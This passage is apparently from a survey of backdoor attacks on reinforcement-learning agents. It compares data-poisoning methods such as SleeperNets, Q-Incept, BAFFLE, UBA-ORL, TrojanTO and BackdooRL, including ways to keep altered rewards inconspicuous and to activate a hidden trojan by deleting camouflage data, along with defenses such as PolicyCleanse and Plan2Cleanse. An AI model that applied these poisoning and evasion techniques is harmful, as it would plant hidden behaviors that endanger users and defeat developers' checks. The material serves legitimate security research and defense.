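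An agent that learns as well as possible will therefore carry the trojan and still do its proper task perfectly. The theorems assume that triggered observations never arise naturally and that adding the trigger never makes two different observations identical. They also assume that the attacker knows the value of every state under the current policy and can set the reward to any number. The guarantee holds for an agent that reaches an optimal policy, but the theorems don't give the number of poisoned states a neural network needs to get close to one.

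### The comparison across six environments

The target actions in the six environments were likely to do harm. In Highway Merge, for example, the agent should move left to make room for a car entering the road, but the target action was to merge right. In Safety Car, the trigger was four false obstacles around the robot car, in an environment that contains only one such obstacle.

Each cell gives the attack success rate, then the clean return as a percentage of an untrojaned agent's return. Percentages above 100% are shown as 100%.

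| Environment | SleeperNets | TrojDRL variant | BadRL variant |
|---|---|---|---|
| Highway Merge | 100% / 99% | 57.2% / 91% | 0.2% / 100% |
| Safety Car | 100% / 97% | 86.7% / 81% | 70.6% / 84% |
| Bitcoin trading | 100% / 100% | 97.5% / 100% | 38.8% / 100% |
| Car Racing | 100% / 97% | 73.0% / 27% | 44.1% / 98% |
| Breakout | 100% / 100% | 99.8% / 98% | 99.3% / 84% |
| Qbert | 100% / 100% | 98.4% / 100% | 47.2% / 100% |

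The success rate is the probability that the agent takes the target action when testers add the trigger to every observation of a clean episode, so it does not measure how much damage the attack does. Each rate is an average of only three training runs, and some vary widely between runs. For example, the TrojDRL variant's 73.0% in Car Racing has a standard deviation of 47 points.

The SleeperNets paper tested reduced versions of both rivals, a TrojDRL variant that could not change the agent's actions and a BadRL variant with a hand-made trigger. It did so to isolate the choice of rewards, and because a fitted trigger could be added to any of the three attacks. That is reasonable for its purpose, but the table doesn't show either rival at full strength. The reduction affects BadRL most, since a hand-made trigger had already cut its success in Breakout from 100% to 4% in Cui and colleagues'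 own tests. BadRL's near-zero result in Highway Merge is also due to the task having few states with a high attack value, so the attack hardly ever poisoned anything.

To separate the two ideas behind SleeperNets, one set of tests had the attacker edit the record after the episode without subtracting the future value in triggered states. In Highway Merge, this version reached 98.9% attack success with c = 20, while the TrojDRL variant reached 57.2% with c = 40. Most of the gain there came from waiting until the episode ended and correcting the previous reward. In Car Racing, the same version reached only about 23%, and subtracting the full future value raised this to between 97% and 100%.

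The attacker can also skip poisoning whenever the trojan's success rate is 100%. This lowered the actual poisoning rate to 0.001% in Breakout and 0.0006% in Bitcoin trading.

### Rewards that look normal

*SleeperNets* acknowledges that the formula can produce altered rewards as large as the environment's future values, which a defender looking for outliers might notice. A follow-up paper by the same three researchers, *Adversarial Inception Backdoor Attacks against Reinforcement Learning* (Rathbun, Oprea and Amato, 2024), measured the altered rewards in Qbert, where natural rewards lie between 0 and 1. Those from TrojDRL and SleeperNets went as high as +6 and as low as −5.

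A defender who knows the normal range of rewards can flag anything outside it without false alarms. Many training programs also routinely clip or rescale rewards, which can remove the attacker's changes even if nobody is looking for them. If rewards in the tray example must stay between 0 and 1, the attacker's best option is to give 1 for dropping the cup and 0 for shelving it. Shelving still returns 0.9 × 5 = 4.5, so the attack fails. Forcing the robot to drop cups during training, as TrojDRL's strong attacker does, doesn't help, because the robot then learns more accurately how little dropping is worth.

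Rathbun and colleagues instead alter the recorded action. After the episode, their attacker looks for a step where the agent's action worked out well, such as shelving a cup. It adds the trigger to that observation and changes the stored action to the target action. In the altered record, the robot dropped a cup in front of a red sticker and went on to a state worth 5. With the highest permitted reward, dropping the cup returns 1 + 4.5 = 5.5, compared with 4.5 for shelving it. At steps that went badly, the attacker also adds the trigger, but it keeps the recorded action and assigns the lowest permitted reward, so actions other than the target look worse when the trigger is present.

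The attacker trains its own estimate of Q on the victim's experience to tell good steps from bad ones, so it doesn't need BadRL's separate simulator. The false actions never take place in the environment, so someone watching the agent train would see ordinary play. But an independent log of the agent's actions would not match the altered record, so comparing the two might reveal the attack.

Rathbun and colleagues prove guarantees similar to the earlier ones while keeping every reward within the natural range. Their proofs assume that the attacker knows the true value of each action, but the working attack, Q-Incept, uses an estimate of it. They compared Q-Incept with the two older attacks, keeping every reward within the range of the clean rewards seen so far. The table gives average attack success rates over five training runs.

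| Environment | Poisoning rate | Q-Incept | SleeperNets | TrojDRL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Breakout | 0.1% | 100% | 100% | 99.3% |
| Safety Car | 0.1% | 100% | 87.0% | 54.0% |
| Qbert | 0.3% | 100% | 55.6% | 22.5% |
| Pacman | 0.3% | 100% | 11.3% | 13.5% |
| Frogger | 0.3% | 100% | 0% | 4.4% |
| CAGE-2 (network defense) | 1% | 93.2% | 0.1% | 5.6% |
| Highway Merge | 10% | 61.6% | 1.5% | 1.2% |

SleeperNets scored 100% on Highway Merge with unlimited rewards and a poisoning rate of 0.5%, but only 1.5% with limited rewards, even at twenty times that poisoning rate. Clipping rewards to their natural range is thus a simple and effective defense against both older attacks in most of these environments. Q-Incept gets past it, but it needed a lot of poisoned data in the harder tasks, and its success in CAGE-2 fell to 31% when the poisoning rate was halved. When Rathbun and colleagues left out the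 relabeled actions, its success in CAGE-2 stayed below 5%.

Results vary almost as much between environments as between attacks. Breakout was by far the easiest to poison, probably because the paddle can often stand still for several steps without penalty. In Frogger, one wrong move down can end the game, so the agent can lose more by taking the target action. Highway Merge has no negative rewards, so the attacker cannot punish other actions, and a crash ends the episode at once. Rathbun and colleagues suggest that the design of the environment could limit trojans.

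### What the trigger and the victim's own training change

BadRL's results suggested that the choice of trigger can matter more than the choice of which moments to poison. TooBadRL (2025) focuses entirely on optimizing triggers to make existing kinds of attack more effective. In *Angel or Demon*, Ma, Lin and colleagues (2026) group it with BadRL and say that optimized triggers reduce the conflict between learning the task and learning the trojan.

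Ma and colleagues study the victim's training choices. Networks trained for a long time on changing data gradually lose the ability to learn new things, which researchers call loss of plasticity. Developers counter it with routine measures such as limiting the size of the weights or resetting inactive neurons. These measures were not designed for security, and most earlier trojan research had left them out.

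The study covers seven such measures, alone and in combination, in 14,664 training cases. The attacks were TrojDRL, BadRL, SleeperNets and UNIDOOR, run on nine control tasks ranging from balancing a pole to controlling simulated robots. The attacker planted the trojan either during the agent's initial training or afterwards, by downloading a finished agent, training it further and republishing it.

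The measures made little difference to trojans planted during the initial training. They mattered more when the attacker started from an already trained agent, where six of the seven weakened the trojan. Limiting the size of the weights had the largest effect, cutting the attack success rate by 17% on average, but it also cut clean performance by 20%, so it is a poor defense. Ma and colleagues argue that a trojan tends to depend on a few unusually large weights, which this measure shrinks along with weights the agent needs for its proper task.

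Sharpness-aware minimization (SAM), a training method that looks for weights at which small changes do not increase the error much, had the opposite effect. In the robot tasks, it raised the average attack success rate from 18% to 33% and clean performance from 75% to 81%. Combining it with other measures raised them to as much as 42% and 92%. Ma and colleagues argue that the trojan causes sharp changes in the training error, and that SAM strengthens the resulting updates until the trojan settles into a stable region. A developer who adopts SAM for ordinary reasons could therefore make a trojan harder to remove.

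The starting figure of 18% is for established attacks, some of which score close to 100% in games. They did far worse at planting a trojan in a finished robot controller.

The sharp changes in training error might also help a defender. Across the study, trojans widened the range of this sharpness by 635%, far more than they changed the other two properties that Ma and colleagues tracked. Ma and colleagues suggest that a developer could watch for abnormal spikes or drops during training. But the normal level varies a lot between tasks, and other causes of such spikes are poorly understood, so there is no general threshold yet. SAM also flattens most of the sharpness that a trojan produces, so this warning sign may be weakest for the strongest trojans. Users who download a finished agent can't use this check because they don't see its training.

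## BAFFLE: trojans hidden in datasets for offline reinforcement learning

In offline reinforcement learning, an agent trains on experience recorded beforehand, often a file of states, actions and rewards that a stranger has published. BAFFLE, an attack by Gong and colleagues, plants a trojan through such a file. An attacker targeting an online agent, by contrast, has to interfere with training or with the finished model. The BAFFLE attacker may have collected the data, may maintain the dataset, or may publish an altered copy, and doesn't know which learning algorithm the downloader will choose.

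The attack is untargeted and is meant to make the agent collect as little reward as possible when the trigger appears. The attacker must also be able to show the trigger to the deployed agent, for instance by putting a small sign on the road.

### Why lowering the rewards is not enough

Suppose the attacker takes records of the robot shelving cups, adds the red sticker to the observations and changes the reward from +1 to −1. An agent trained on these records learns not to shelve cups when it sees the sticker, but does not learn to drop them. It may hold on to the cup or put it back on the table, which does little damage.

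The attacker could instead look for low-reward actions in the dataset and relabel them as good ones. However, people usually record data from a policy that works reasonably well, so the worst action in the dataset may only be mediocre. For example, recordings of a competent robot may not include any dropped cups. TrojDRL's weak attacker could wait for the agent to try the target action, but an offline agent takes no actions during training.

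### The three steps

BAFFLE finds the bad actions by training an agent to fail:

1. The attacker trains an agent on the clean dataset with the objective reversed, so that it minimizes its expected return. An ordinary offline algorithm can do this.
2. The attacker picks some of the records at random, feeds their states to this weak agent and notes which actions it chooses.
3. In each of these records, the attacker adds the trigger to the state, replaces the action with the bad one and sets a high reward. The altered records then replace the originals.

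The false reward is the 75th percentile of the rewards in the dataset, since many very high rewards would look suspicious. *SleeperNets* proved that a fixed reward can fail if other actions lead to better states later. BAFFLE probably avoids much of this problem the same way Q-Incept later did. The attacker leaves the rest of the recording unchanged, so an algorithm that adds the value of the next state to the reward will credit the bad action with the result of the original, successful one.

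The first step would not work online, because an agent that minimizes its return by trial and error soon learns to make the robot fall over at the start. It then never reaches the states in which the robot runs at full speed, so it cannot learn which action would do the most damage there. An offline dataset already covers many such states, so the weak agent can learn a bad action for each of them.

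### Tests on three robots and a car

Gong and colleagues tested BAFFLE on four tasks, using public datasets from D4RL, a benchmark for offline reinforcement learning. In three of the tasks, the agent makes a simulated robot (Hopper, Half-Cheetah or Walker2D) move forward as fast as possible, using 11 or 17 sensor readings. The trigger in these tasks sets three velocity readings to their median values in the dataset. The fourth task is lane-keeping in the driving simulator CARLA, where the trigger is a white patch covering less than 1% of the camera image.

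BAFFLE altered 10% of each dataset, which is 200,000 records for Hopper, 100,000 each for Half-Cheetah and Walker2D, and 10,000 for the driving task. It then trained agents with nine offline algorithms. Without the trigger, performance fell by 3.4% on average. The drop was 9.6% in Hopper, 3.0% in Walker2D and under 1% in the other two tasks. Higher poisoning rates, up to 40%, generally caused larger drops.

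BAFFLE measures the damage as the share of an agent's lead over the weak agent that is lost when the trigger appears. In Walker2D, for example, an agent trained with the algorithm AWAC earned a return of 3,278 without the trigger and 1,044 with it, while the weak agent earned 137. The AWAC agent therefore lost 2,234 of its 3,141-point lead, or 71.1%. The table gives the average loss over all nine algorithms for different ways of showing the trigger.

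| Task | One step in every 50 | One step in every 10 | 5 steps in a row | 20 steps in a row |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper | 28.3% | 45.8% | 44.2% | 63.2% |
| Half-Cheetah | 12.9% | 36.2% | 10.5% | 53.9% |
| Walker2D | 14.9% | 59.9% | 26.0% | 64.7% |
| Driving | 5.2% | 20.1% | 22.4% | 47.4% |

One long trigger does more damage than many short ones. A robot episode lasts 1,000 steps, so a trigger at every 50th step affects as many steps as a single 20-step trigger, but the single trigger reduced the agents' performance two to four times as much. Driving episodes last about 200 steps, so the comparable schedule there is a trigger at every tenth step, which reduced performance by 20.1%, compared with 47.4% for the single trigger. A robot can probably recover from one bad movement but not from 20 in a row.

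The average loss on the driving task overstates the attack's effect, because five of the nine algorithms never learned to drive. The best clean agent earned 440 and the weak agent −143, while these five earned between −34 and 49 even without the trigger. One of them fell from −16 to −135 with the trigger, which counts as a loss of 94.0%. The IQL agent, which drove well, fell only from 420 to 379. The average loss for the four algorithms that learned to drive was about a third.

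Gong and colleagues also showed the trigger to clean agents, in one step out of every 20. Their performance fell by 3.3%, compared with 27.4% for the poisoned agents, so the trojan caused most of the damage. None of the nine algorithms was immune. With the 20-step trigger, the performance of behavioral cloning fell by 59.9% on average, even though it doesn't use the false reward and only copies the recorded actions. Attacks on VLAs through poisoned robot demonstrations exploit the same weakness.

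### Fine-tuning and detection

A user who suspects that a downloaded agent contains a trojan might try to remove it by training the agent further on clean data. Gong and colleagues tested this by training agents on the original versions of the altered records for a tenth of the initial training time. Performance with the trigger present improved by only 3.4% in Hopper, 8.1% in Half-Cheetah and 1.2% in the driving task, and it fell by 0.9% in Walker2D.

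Gong and colleagues also tested the three detectors that Kiourti and colleagues had examined. Activation clustering and spectral signatures flag individual records, so they were scored with F1, which combines the share of flagged records that are poisoned with the share of poisoned records that are flagged. A perfect detector scores 1, and one that flags 100 records, 20 of them poisoned, while missing 80 poisoned records scores 0.2. The two detectors averaged 0.12 in Hopper, 0.07 in Half-Cheetah, 0.21 in Walker2D and 0.34 in the driving task. Neural Cleanse found a trigger in two of the 36 agents.

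These averages include a few successes. In the driving task, activation clustering found every poisoned record with no false alarms when it examined the agent trained with the algorithm CQL. It scored above 0.9 on two other agents and zero on three. A defender who has the dataset can train several agents on it, and one such result would reveal the poisoning, but the defender would still have to work out which of nine conflicting results to believe.

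Bharti and colleagues' projection filter helped most agents only slightly. Its largest gain was for the algorithm BEAR in Half-Cheetah, where the return under the trigger rose from 3,090 to 4,021, close to the 4,100 the agent earned without the trigger. For behavioral cloning in Hopper, the return under the trigger rose from 911 to 1,502, still less than half of the 3,544 the agent earned without it. The filter removes whatever never varies in clean data, but the trigger uses median velocity readings, which are ordinary in that data.

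### Would anyone notice 10%?

Whether an attacker can alter 10% of a dataset depends on who the attacker is. Someone who publishes a whole dataset can easily alter any share of it, but a contributor to a pooled collection would find this much harder. SmolVLA's demonstrations, for example, came from 481 community datasets. An average dataset therefore supplied about 0.2% of the demonstrations, and an attacker would need about 48 of them to reach 10%. At this rate, BAFFLE is mainly a threat from publishers, maintainers and people who redistribute altered copies. Gong and colleagues recommend that owners publish a hash of each dataset, a short string computed from the file that changes if anyone edits it. This exposes an altered copy, but it doesn't help if the original publisher is the attacker.

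A drop of 3.4% is unlikely to alarm a user who has no clean agent to compare with, but the damage can be much larger. In *CS-GBA*, Zhao, Qiu and colleagues (2026) reran BAFFLE at a 10% poisoning rate with three algorithms on three robot tasks. With CQL on a Hopper dataset, the clean return fell to 951, compared with about 2,000 for an untouched agent. They partly blame the trigger, because median readings are so common in normal running that the agent may confuse clean states with triggered ones.

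The altered records should also be easy to spot in the dataset. In the Half-Cheetah data, the same three velocity values and the same reward would recur together in 100,000 of a million records. Real sensor readings almost never repeat exactly, so a simple count of repeated values would probably reveal the altered records. The next recorded state would also not follow from the false action. The detectors that Gong and colleagues tried examine the trained network and do not check for either sign.

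An attacker could alter fewer records by choosing them more carefully. BAFFLE's reviewers criticized its random choice of records, and Gong and colleagues replied that choosing them by a rule could leave a pattern. Zhao and colleagues use a rule based on temporal-difference error, the gap between the value a critic predicts and the reward plus the discounted value of the next state. They train their own critic on the clean data, calculate each record's error, and poison the 5% of records with the largest errors, because these change a critic most during training.

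They also adapt the trigger and the action to algorithms such as CQL, which assign low values to actions that are rare in the data. The trigger sets one sensor reading to its 95th percentile and leaves the readings that normally move with it unchanged, so each reading is plausible but the combination is rare. The bad action is the recorded action shifted in small steps toward a lower value, so it stays close to actions in the data.

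With 5% of the data poisoned, Zhao and colleagues' attack cut a CQL agent's return in Walker2D from 3,430 to 452 when the trigger appeared in every tenth step. BAFFLE poisoned twice as much data and left the agent with 1,336. When Zhao and colleagues used their own trigger and actions on a random 5% of records, the return was 2,972, so most of the damage came from choosing which records to poison. Their full attack hardly hurt the agent when the trigger appeared in every 20th step, with a return of 3,166. At a poisoning rate of 10%, it also ruined clean performance in Hopper. Even a 5% rate means altering 50,000 records in a dataset of a million, which is more than most contributors could supply.

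### Decision Transformers

BAFFLE's false rewards matter to algorithms that estimate future returns. A Decision Transformer instead learns to predict the recorded actions in the same datasets. It reads the last 20 or so steps as a sequence, much as a language model reads words. Each step consists of a state, an action and the return-to-go, which is the sum of the rewards still to come. In use, the operator specifies a high return, and the model produces the kind of actions that accompanied high returns in the data.

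This is a form of imitation, so changing the rewards on poisoned steps should have little effect. *TrojanTO* confirmed this in experiments. Attack success and clean performance followed nearly the same course during training whatever reward the attacker used. TrojanTO's attack therefore leaves rewards unchanged and alters a trained model instead of a dataset. The attacker needs only ten recorded episodes, which they can collect by running the model.

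The attacker keeps only long episodes, since these usually come from successful runs, and adds the trigger to a single step in each training batch. The model's weights then change to reduce a combined error:

L = L_p + λL_c

L_p is the squared distance between the model's action on the triggered step and the target action. L_c is the squared distance between the model's actions on clean steps and the recorded actions. λ sets the weight of clean performance. The attacker alternates between adjusting the trigger's values and adjusting the model, so each adapts to the other.

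*TrojanTO* tested its attack on three model designs and six tasks, including maze navigation and a robot hand turning a pen. An attack counted as a success only if every component of the action came within a set distance of the target after a single triggered step. *TrojanTO* had an average success rate of 71.9%, and its models kept 91.4% of their clean performance. BAFFLE had a success rate of 36.9% and kept 79.2% of clean performance with 10% of the data poisoned. *TrojanTO* contrasts that 10% with its own 0.3%, which is ten episodes of an average dataset, but the two attacks assume different access, because BAFFLE's attacker never touches the model and *TrojanTO*'s can change its weights.

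The averages also combine very different success rates, such as 100% in Half-Cheetah and 30% in the maze with the original Decision Transformer. Success also depended heavily on the target action. Pushing every joint to its limit worked almost every time, but a target of zero for every joint worked in only 11% of trials in Walker2D. Earlier studies often used extreme target actions, which may have inflated their success rates.

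The attacker can also train the model to keep repeating the target action after the trigger disappears. This worked for 15 steps in the tests, but the repetition has to stop once the triggered step drops out of the sequence the model reads.

Fine-tuning worked much better here than against BAFFLE. Further training on ten clean episodes, for a tenth of the original training steps, brought the attack's success rate in Half-Cheetah close to zero and preserved clean performance. This may be because the attacker had also planted the trojan with a short fine-tuning run. However, the model's triggered actions stayed close to the target, so fine-tuning may have only weakened the trojan. The projection filter blocked the trigger but left the agents with less than a fifth of their clean performance, and activation clustering found nothing.

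### A trojan that becomes active when data is deleted

Gong and colleagues suggested that developers could remove a trojan by machine unlearning, which removes the influence of chosen training data from a trained model. A provider may also have to do this when a contributor withdraws their records under privacy law. Retraining the model without the records removes their influence exactly. TrajDeleter, a tool for offline reinforcement learning, approximates the result by adjusting the trained agent.

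*UBA-ORL* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026) uses such a deletion to activate a trojan. The attacker contributes two batches of episodes. The first follows BAFFLE, with the trigger, a weak agent's actions and a high reward. The second is camouflage, with the same trigger and high reward but the original good actions. In the cup example, the robot drops cups in front of the sticker in the first batch and shelves them there in the second. After training, the attacker asks the provider to delete the camouflage.

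Suppose a robot copies its training data, and 2.5% of the episodes show it dropping a cup in front of the sticker while 7.5% show it shelving the cup there. The robot will drop the cup about a quarter of the time when it sees the sticker. If those 7.5% are removed, it will drop the cup every time it sees the sticker. Algorithms that estimate future returns don't follow these proportions, and Wang and colleagues treat the competition between the two sets of episodes as an intuition rather than a guarantee.

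They tested three algorithms in Hopper and Walker2D, retraining each agent from scratch after the deletion. The table shows how much return the agents lose when the trigger is present for up to ten steps in a row. The BAFFLE column reports their own rerun with 10% of the data poisoned.

| Task and algorithm | UBA-ORL before deletion | UBA-ORL after deletion | BAFFLE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper, TD3+BC | 4.8% | 25.7% | 26.2% |
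| Walker2D, TD3+BC | 4.0% | 25.2% | 11.7% |
| Hopper, BCQ | 19.2% | 45.2% | 20.9% |
| Walker2D, BCQ | −6.2% | 33.1% | 22.2% |
| Hopper, IQL | 26.0% | 39.3% | 0.0% |
| Walker2D, IQL | 12.7% | 32.3% | 15.0% |

The loss caused by the trigger grew after the deletion in every case. Deleting the same number of clean episodes had little effect, so the increase came from removing the camouflage. The camouflage did not always hide the trojan, however. With IQL in Hopper, the trigger already reduced the return by 26.0% before the deletion, which a provider who tested for it would notice. In Walker2D with BCQ, the return under the trigger barely changed after the deletion, from 1,822 to 1,777. The loss appeared because the return without the trigger rose from 1,716 to 2,654, so the poisoned data had probably been lowering the agent's normal performance.

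The BAFFLE column also shows how much results depend on the setup. With IQL in Hopper, the rerun's agent lost no performance under the trigger, while Gong and colleagues had measured a loss of 86.3% with a trigger of the same length. The rerun's trigger used six sensor readings at high values, while the original used three at their medians.

Wang and colleagues assume a provider that tracks each uploaded batch and lets a contributor withdraw one batch while leaving another. The attack fails if the provider deletes everything from a contributor at once, although an attacker with two accounts could presumably get around this. The attack also depends more on the victim than BAFFLE does, because the weak agent used the same algorithm as the victim and the share of camouflage varied from one combination to the next. The total came to 10% of the data in five cases and 15% in the sixth. When TrajDeleter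 replaced full retraining, the trojan still became active in all three cases tested, with 69% to 91% of the increase that retraining gave.

### Defenses

Wang and colleagues did not test any defenses. They suggest that providers compare how an agent responds to triggers immediately before and after each deletion, but a provider normally does not know the trigger.

Defenses that ignore the trigger and watch the agent's behavior avoid this difficulty. *BehaviorGuard* (Yu, Yin et al., 2026) reports that trojaned policies choose actions with a different distribution from clean ones, mainly in the tails of the distribution, even when no trigger is present. The defense looks for this shift while the agent is running and suppresses suspicious actions. The paper reports better results than earlier defenses for single agents and groups of agents. The method was designed for deep reinforcement learning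 in general, not for poisoned datasets, but it could suit a user who cannot tell which records in a downloaded dataset to trust, because it judges the agent's actions. If an agent's provider accepts deletion requests, any check made before deployment would have to be repeated after each deletion.

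## BackdooRL: an opponent's moves as the trigger, and the search for hidden triggers

Most of the attacks described so far require someone to change what the agent observes, which is difficult in the physical world. An attacker can drive a car into the view of a self-driving car's camera but cannot make a landmark disappear from the image. BackdooRL (Wang et al., 2021) therefore limits the attacker to making moves. The victim plays a simulated game against another agent, and switches to a losing policy after seeing that opponent make a short sequence of legal moves, which serves as the trigger.

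### Combining a winning policy with a losing one

The attacker is a developer who trains a policy for a client or publishes one for download, and so controls the whole training process. The client can read the code around the network and would notice a suspicious rule there, but cannot tell from the weights what the network has learned.

One wrong move seldom loses a match, so the victim has to keep playing badly after the opponent returns to normal play. The victim is therefore an LSTM, like Yang and colleagues' grid-world agent, and its internal memory can outlast the trigger. This memory fades over some hundreds of steps, so the victim also has to lose quickly.

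Wang and colleagues first trained a separate policy to lose. They kept the opponent's policy fixed and rewarded the learner at each step with c − R, where R is the game's normal reward and c is a negative constant. Subtracting R rewards losing, and c penalizes every extra step. An agent that stood still would also lose, but more slowly. In a race between four-legged "ants", for example, a motionless ant blocks its opponent's path. The trained policy lost in 12% to 51% fewer steps than a motionless agent, depending on the game.

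They then wrote a rule that switches from a winning policy to the losing policy when the trigger appears. Anyone reading the code would see such a rule, so they used it only to produce training data. The rule-based agent played matches against an opponent that showed the trigger in some of them, and the LSTM learned to copy its recorded actions by behavioral cloning. The rule used a flag that marked whether the trigger had occurred, but the recordings leave this flag out, so the network has to recognize the trigger from the opponent's movements.

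### Results in four games

The games run in a physics simulator, and the agents are ants with eight joints or humanoids with 17. In Run to Goal, two agents face each other and race to opposite finish lines. In You Shall Not Pass, one agent tries to reach a line that the other defends. In Sumo, an agent wins if it has touched its opponent and is still standing after the opponent falls.

The trigger was the opponent standing still, usually at the start of the match. Wang and colleagues chose it because a human observer would hardly notice it, yet it differs from normal play. Each cell below gives the victim's wins, ties and losses over 1,000 matches. The first column of results comes from two normal agents playing each other.

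| Game | Normal agent | Trojaned, no trigger | Trojaned, trigger shown |
|---|---|---|---|
| Run to Goal (ants) | 51.0% / 3.0% / 46.0% | 49.9% / 5.1% / 45.0% | 23.8% / 2.4% / 73.8% |
| Run to Goal (humanoids) | 47.4% / 1.4% / 51.2% | 47.1% / 0.7% / 52.2% | 9.9% / 69.3% / 20.8% |
| You Shall Not Pass | 49.5% / 0% / 50.5% | 49.9% / 0% / 50.1% | 17.0% / 0% / 83.0% |
| Sumo | 35.5% / 34.4% / 30.1% | 28.1% / 42.2% / 29.7% | 10.9% / 54.7% / 34.4% |

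The trigger cut the victim's win rate by 17 to 37 percentage points. These are large drops, since an agent in an even match wins only about half the time. Wang and colleagues also write that the victim's losses rose by 4% to 33%, but their figures show this in only three of the games. In the humanoid race, the victim's losses fell from 52.2% to 20.8% and most matches ended in a tie. The trigger would therefore suit an attacker who only wants to keep the victim from winning, but one who wants to win the race would do better without it.

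Longer triggers worked better. In You Shall Not Pass, standing still for five steps cut the victim's win rate to 27.8%, and 30 steps cut it to zero. With the ants, it took 100 steps to lower the win rate to 5.0%. Leaning to the left or bending the left arm also worked as triggers. In the ant race, the trojan had little effect when the trigger appeared in 10% of the training data (a win rate of 44.2%) and a strong effect at 40% (26.0%). These poisoning rates are far higher than TrojDRL's or BadRL's, but this attacker produces all the training data and doesn't need to keep the rate low.

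Wang and colleagues tried to remove the trojan by training the victim further on 1,000 normal matches. When the opponent showed the trigger, the retrained victim's win rate was 7 to 15 points higher than before in three games and about 5 points lower in the humanoid race. Another 500 passes over the data changed almost nothing. They suggest that normal matches hardly ever contain the trigger, so training on them doesn't make the network forget its response to it.

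### Triggers in traffic and in time

*Stop-and-Go* (2020), by Yue Wang, Sarkar and colleagues, had already used movement as a trigger. It planted a trojan in a learned system for controlling traffic congestion, which an attacker could activate by accelerating or braking one of the cars. BackdooRL describes this as a limited way of manipulating observations, because it relies on well-understood traffic physics and the controller does not compete with the cars. But it is arguably the more realistic attack, since an attacker needs only a car and a public road to show the trigger.

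Yinbo Yu, Liu and colleagues (2022) spread the trigger over time in another way, using a sequence of observations instead of a single one.

### Why a search for a patch fails

Neural Cleanse found the trigger of TrojDRL's targeted trojan by searching for a small patch that always produces the same output. BackdooRL's trigger is a sequence of the opponent's moves and has no fixed place in the observation. A typical trigger lasts 25 steps, and a humanoid opponent sets 17 joints at each step, so the search would cover 425 continuous numbers. The defender also doesn't know how long the trigger is, and can't write these numbers directly into the victim's observation because an opponent has to perform the moves in the simulator.

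The victim's reaction is equally hard to search for, because it consists of dozens of different actions that together lose the match, and no single action reveals the trojan. Bharti and colleagues' projection filter would probably not help either, since an opponent's posture varies all the time in clean play.

### PolicyCleanse: training an opponent to find the trigger

*PolicyCleanse* (Guo, Li and colleagues, 2022) looks for trojans by training an opponent to find the moves that make the victim fail. The defender must be able to run the victim in its environment and see its rewards, but does not need the victim's weights or training data.

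The method exploits the losing policy, because a triggered victim does badly even if its opponent stands still or moves at random. This becomes clear after about 40 steps, so each training round has two phases. The opponent first acts for 10 steps against a humanoid or 40 against an ant, and receives the negative of the victim's reward at each step. It then stops acting for 50 steps while the defender adds up the victim's negated rewards. If the total is abnormally high, the opponent gets +1,000 for its first-phase moves, and otherwise −1,000. For humanoids, the test is simply whether the victim falls over.

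For ants, the defender sets a threshold for abnormal behavior by running the victim 500 times against a motionless opponent. The threshold is the median of the totals from these runs plus 4 × 1.4826 times their median distance from that median. If the median were 10 and the median distance 5, the threshold would be about 39.7.

The starting position can affect whether a trojan activates, so the defender trains several opponents, each from a different random starting seed, and flags the victim if any of them succeeds. Guo and colleagues tested 50 trojaned and 50 clean agents for each game. Some of the trojaned agents moved at random or stood still when triggered instead of using BackdooRL's losing policy. The method flagged all the trojaned agents and none of the clean ones.

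The number of seeds a defender needs is less clear. In one test, three seeds were enough to catch every trojan. But a single seed's success rate was as low as 11.6% for ants, and at that rate three seeds would find a trojan only about 31% of the time. A defender would need 25 seeds for a 95% chance. A run of 1,000 training rounds took more than two hours on a 2018 graphics card.

The opponent often finds moves that differ from the attacker's exact trigger but have a similar effect. In Sumo, even an untrained opponent could activate the trojan in the victims. Guo and colleagues think these victims had overfitted to normal opponents. A trojan like this would probably activate by accident in ordinary use.

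To remove the trojan, the defender records the matches that the victim lost after seeing the moves. The defender then replaces each of the victim's recorded actions with the one that would have earned the most reward from that point on, found by searching the simulator. The victim learns by behavioral cloning from these corrected matches and from normal ones. Unlike BackdooRL's fine-tuning, this trains the network on the trigger together with a good response. The victim's win rate was at least 3% higher than with fine-tuning in every game. About 1,000 to 1,500 corrected samples worked best.

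Guo and colleagues also tested an attacker who knows about the defense. This attacker makes the losing policy less drastic, then repeatedly runs PolicyCleanse and adjusts the policy until PolicyCleanse no longer finds anything. The attack succeeded in all four games after 10 to 13 rounds. However, the resulting trojans were at least 19.6% less effective and took 14% to 59% longer to make the victim lose, and in three games the victim did almost as well as an agent that had not seen the trigger. This trade-off between evading the defense and harming the victim applies to trojans that make an agent lose. PolicyCleanse would miss a trojan that serves the attacker without lowering the victim's reward, however strong it is.

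### Plan2Cleanse: searching for the trigger by planning

*Plan2Cleanse* (Chen, Chin and colleagues, 2026) searches for the trigger moves directly, without training an opponent. It uses Monte Carlo tree search, a planning method best known from Go programs. The method builds a tree of possible move sequences, tries them in a simulator and mostly explores the branches where the victim has done worst so far.

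Each round of the search has four steps:

1. Follow the tree from the starting state to a point where the opponent could try a new move.
2. Choose the move. With a fixed probability it is random. Otherwise it comes from the region around the best move tried at that point.
3. Play the move and the rest of the sequence in the simulator, and add up the victim's negated rewards.
4. Pass the result back up the tree, so that each earlier move gets the score of the best sequence that starts with it.

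The region in step 2 contains every move that is closer to the best one than to any other move tried. Suppose a move is a single number between −1 and 1, and the program has tried −0.5, 0.2 and 0.8. If 0.2 worked best, the next move comes from between −0.15 and 0.5. The regions shrink as the program tries more moves, so the search focuses on promising moves. Step 4 keeps the best score instead of the average because a single reliable sequence is enough to expose a trojan. Finally, the program replays the best sequences to check that they make the victim fail.

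This search takes place before deployment. During deployment, a separate safeguard compares each of the opponent's moves with the triggers the search found. If a move falls in a dangerous region, the safeguard simulates several hundred short continuations from the current state. It tries the victim's own action and slightly altered versions of it, then carries out the one with the highest estimated return. The safeguard doesn't change the victim's weights, and the victim acts as usual when no known trigger appears.

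Chen and colleagues call this black-box access because the defender needs neither the weights nor clean training data. The defender does need a simulator that can start from any state, and the safeguard also needs it during use. Chen and colleagues expect the method to tolerate moderate errors in the simulator, but they tested its robustness with noisy and infrequent rewards, not with inaccurate physics.

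They tested the search on BackdooRL-style trojans in the two races and in a simulated mobile-phone network, where the trigger is a sequence of signal measurements from a malicious phone. The network trojans differed in how readily they responded to their trigger. The table shows the share of 500 seeds for which each method found a trigger within 1,000 episodes.

| Setting | Random moves | PolicyCleanse | Plan2Cleanse |
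|---|---|---|---|
| Ant race | 58.6% | 59.5% | 94.6% |
| Humanoid race | 3.0% | 60.9% | 99.7% |
| Phone network, highly responsive trojan | 1.3% | 94.9% | 93.6% |
| Phone network, moderately responsive trojan | 2.0% | 48.4% | 90.6% |
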